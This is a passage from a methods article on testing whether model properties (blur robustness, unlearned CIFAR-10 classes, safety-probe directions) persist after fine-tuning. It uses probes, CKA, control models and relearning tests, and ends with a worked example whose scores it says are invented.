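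CKA is still useful as a warning of widespread change, and it ranked Xia's CLIP runs well, but it can't show that a particular feature has survived.

### Unused and relocated information

A model may ignore a property that a probe can read from one of its layers. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) finds that sentence representations can encode linguistic properties that the model's task doesn't require. To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to intervene, for instance by removing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the model's answers change as expected.

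The probe may also be detecting something that merely correlates with the property. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four language models to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones, and compared them with a classifier that used only the text. The comparison used AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt ranks above a random safe one. When both classes contained the same alarming words, as in killing a person and killing a Python process, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the text classifier's. On prompts from other sources, the difference was as small as 0.03 for one model, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A test of blur tolerance could use a classifier trained on raw pixels as the equivalent baseline.

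A probe can fail because the information has moved. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), probes fitted to a model dropped to nearly chance within 1,500 steps of further training. Dingeto then fitted a map from the new activations h back to the old ones, without using any labels, and the old probes worked again in all nine cases. The map consisted of a matrix M and a constant shift c. Applying a probe with weights w and offset b after such a map gives

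w · (Mh + c) + b = (Mᵀw) · h + (w · c + b)

which is just another linear probe on the new activations. The information had been linearly readable all along, in a different direction. In another of Dingeto's experiments, newly trained probes also lost accuracy, and Dingeto concludes that the information itself was gone. Strictly, a linear probe can only show that the information is no longer linearly readable.

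A probe trained before fine-tuning can still work afterward. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to two models that developers had fine-tuned from the original. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by no more than 0.027 on the main test set. An old probe that still works is therefore good evidence that a feature has stayed readable in much the same form. If the old probe fails, the researcher needs to train a new one before concluding anything.

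### Why the baseline for erasure is not zero

Even a newly trained probe needs a control, a model that never trained on the class being tested. Yong and colleagues trained a network on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, leaving out airplanes. The network never answered "airplane", but a probe trained on its features with all ten labels recognised 45.1% of airplanes, compared with 10% for guessing. Features learned from the other classes evidently help to identify airplanes. If a model that trained on airplanes and then "forgot" them also gives a probe accuracy of 45%, that result is not evidence that it kept anything it learned from the airplane pictures.

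The control also gives a scale for what remains:

retained share = (score after − control's score) / (score before − control's score)

The table applies this to four unlearning methods, all of which cut the model's own accuracy on airplanes to nearly zero. Here, CKA measures similarity to the retrained models on airplane images, and relearning means returning to 90% accuracy on those images.

| Model | Probe accuracy | Retained share | CKA with retrained models | Epochs to relearn |
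|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2 | 100% | 0.58 | – |
| Retrained without airplanes | 45.1 | 0% | 0.80 | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) |
| SCRUB | 46.0 | 2% | 0.52 | 4–5 |
| SSD | 70.2 | 47% | 0.60 | 25–35 |
| POUR-D | 70.2 | 47% | 0.63 | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) |
| Amnesiac | 74.7 | 56% | 0.09 | not reached |

Without the control, a probe accuracy of 70.2% would suggest that SSD had left 71% of the original ability in place.

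The tests also disagree, so a researcher who ran only one could have reached a different conclusion depending on which they chose. SCRUB resembles a retrained model on the probe but not on CKA, and it relearned quickly, but its performance on every other class fell. Amnesiac has the highest probe accuracy of the four methods and by far the lowest CKA, and none of its three runs relearned airplanes within the allotted training.

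The 45% may be too high as a measure of what a network learns from the other nine classes. All the CIFAR-10 networks in the study, including the retrained ones, started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, so some of the useful features may come from CIFAR-100. The comparison is still fair because the original network had the same start. A control should differ from the tested model only in the training whose effect is in question.

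Among the ten retrained networks, CKA on airplanes mostly lay between 0.78 and 0.84. A score outside that range indicates a real difference, but a score inside it doesn't rule one out. The choice of layer also matters. In the first three of the four stages that Yong and colleagues compared, even the original network scored about 0.9 against a retrained one, so CKA had little difference to detect there.

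### The procedure

1. Define the property and its score before looking at any results. "Robust to blur" could mean accuracy on test pictures blurred at σ = 4 pixels. A different blur, or a different set of pictures, is a different claim.

2. Measure the property after every stage of training and in a control model. Geirhos and colleagues did not report shape bias for their jointly trained network, which is one reason nobody knows how much of it the last round of ImageNet training removed.

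3. Test the exact checkpoint (saved set of weights) that the claim concerns. This is easy to get wrong. Xia points out that loading a LoRA checkpoint into an unmodified CLIP would measure the pretrained model instead. Averaging or compressing the weights also produces a new model to test.

4. Compare models at the same in-distribution accuracy. If that isn't possible, fit a trend to ordinary models and measure effective robustness.

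5. Combine three kinds of test. The output test uses the model's own answers and decides whether the model has the property. For the representation test, train new probes on the altered inputs, for example on blurred pictures, and do the same for the control. For the relearning test, count the training steps until the property returns, compare with the control, and check that the model hasn't lost its other abilities in the process.

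6. Repeat the fine-tuning with different learning rates, durations and random seeds, and with another optimizer if users might choose one, since that alone changed the results for CLIP.

Results can depend heavily on the random seed. Ding and colleagues used a published collection of 100 BERT models, all fine-tuned from the same weights to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models had similar in-distribution accuracy, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to nearly 60% on misleading pairs, in which the sentences share their words but one doesn't follow from the other. Repeating fine-tuning with new seeds also doesn't reveal whether the pretraining run was lucky, and in Yang and Park's map experiment the pretraining seed mattered far more than the fine-tuning seed.

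### A worked example with invented scores

A company might pretrain a network on blurred and sharp photographs and advertise that its pretraining makes classifiers robust to blur. A customer might then fine-tune the network on sharp photographs of 20 bird species and want to know whether the claim holds for the fine-tuned network.

The numbers in the next table are made up. The first three rows are reference models, and the other five are alternative results for the customer's model. Each score is an average over five seeds, and repeated runs differ by about three points or 100 steps. The probe is a new output layer trained on blurred bird images, with the rest of the network frozen. Relearning means training the whole network on blurred bird images until it classifies 70% of new ones correctly.

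| Model | Sharp pictures | Blurred pictures | Probe, blurred pictures | Steps to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's network, frozen, with output layer trained on sharp birds | 84 | 70 | 74 | 0 |
| Control trained only on sharp birds | 72 | 24 | 38 | 2,400 |
| Control pretrained on sharp photographs, then fine-tuned on birds | 90 | 35 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Customer's model: tolerance kept | 90 | 62 | 72 | 100 |
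| Customer's model: tolerance unused | 90 | 36 | 71 | 150 |
| Customer's model: no trace found | 90 | 35 | 51 | 980 |
| Customer's model: tests disagree | 90 | 36 | 51 | 400 |
| Customer's model: training stopped early | 80 | 52 | 66 | 300 |

The "tolerance kept" scores support the claim. The customer's classifier and the control pretrained on sharp photographs are equally accurate on sharp pictures, but the classifier scores 27 points higher on blurred ones. That is 77% of the 35-point advantage the company's network had before fine-tuning. If the control had also scored 62% on blurred pictures, the classifier would still be robust to blur, but the company's special pretraining would not be the reason.

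In the "tolerance unused" case, the claim is false for the current model, because its 36% is no better than the control's 35% given the variation between runs. But the probe retains (71 − 50)/(74 − 50), or 88%, of its advantage, so fine-tuning left most of the useful features in place but unused. The customer could probably restore much of the tolerance by training a new output layer on some blurred bird images.

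A result of "no trace found" also refutes the claim, and in this case a new output layer would not help much. Overwriting would produce these scores, but they don't prove it happened, since a nonlinear probe or a probe on a lower layer might still find a trace.

In the "tests disagree" case, the claim fails again, but the cause is unclear. The model relearns in 400 steps, compared with 1,000 for the control, yet the probe finds nothing extra. Traces of blur training may survive in lower layers, or the company's pretraining may have produced weights that adapt quickly to anything. To separate these explanations, the customer could train both models on noisy pictures. If the company's model also learned to handle noise faster, its advantage would not be specific to blur.

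The model whose "training stopped early" neither supports nor refutes the claim. It handles blur better than the control, but it is ten points worse on sharp pictures, and after further training its accuracy on blurred pictures might be anywhere from 35% to 60%. The customer can either train it until it reaches 90% on sharp pictures or compare it with a version of the control that also scores 80% on them.

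The control trained only on birds is not enough to test this claim. It scores 24%, so if it were the only control, the "no trace found" model would seem to have gained an 11-point advantage from blur training. The other control shows that pretraining on any large set of photographs gives the same advantage.

Finally, suppose that the "tolerance kept" scores came from a learning rate of 0.00001, and that accuracy on blurred pictures fell to 37% at 0.0001. The company could then claim robustness only for customers who use the lower rate, and it would have to test the rates in between to find where the model loses its robustness.

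### Cost and a cheaper minimum

For this example, three starting points, three learning rates, two durations and five seeds add up to 90 fine-tuning runs, each followed by a probe and a relearning run. That can be practical for small models and datasets like those in Xia's experiments. The control that needs its own pretraining usually takes the most compute. A customer who can't pretrain one could substitute a published network with the same architecture and ordinary pretraining, but a difference in blur tolerance might then also come from the amount of data or the optimizer.

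Doing the output test first saves work. If the fine-tuned model handles blur no better than the control, the claim is false for that model, and probes and relearning are worth running only if someone wants to know why or to repair the model.

A reasonable minimum is six fine-tuning runs, three starting from the company's network and three from an ordinary pretrained network, all using the settings planned for the final product. The customer then measures each model's accuracy on sharp and blurred pictures. If the two networks were equally tolerant of blur, all three of the company's models would beat all three of the others by luck once in 20 experiments. With five runs per network, a complete win like this would happen by luck once in 252. These odds account only for random variation in fine-tuning, because each group starts from a single pretrained network.

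The minimum test can show that one network performs better than the other for a particular dataset, type of blur and set of training choices. It can't show which part of the pretraining made the difference, or whether the advantage would remain at a higher learning rate. CKA is easy enough to add as an early warning, but it can't replace the output test. For blur, the output test takes almost no extra work anyway, because software can blur the pictures the customer already has. A claim about photographs from another country or another kind of camera requires new labeled pictures, and collecting them may cost more than all six training runs.
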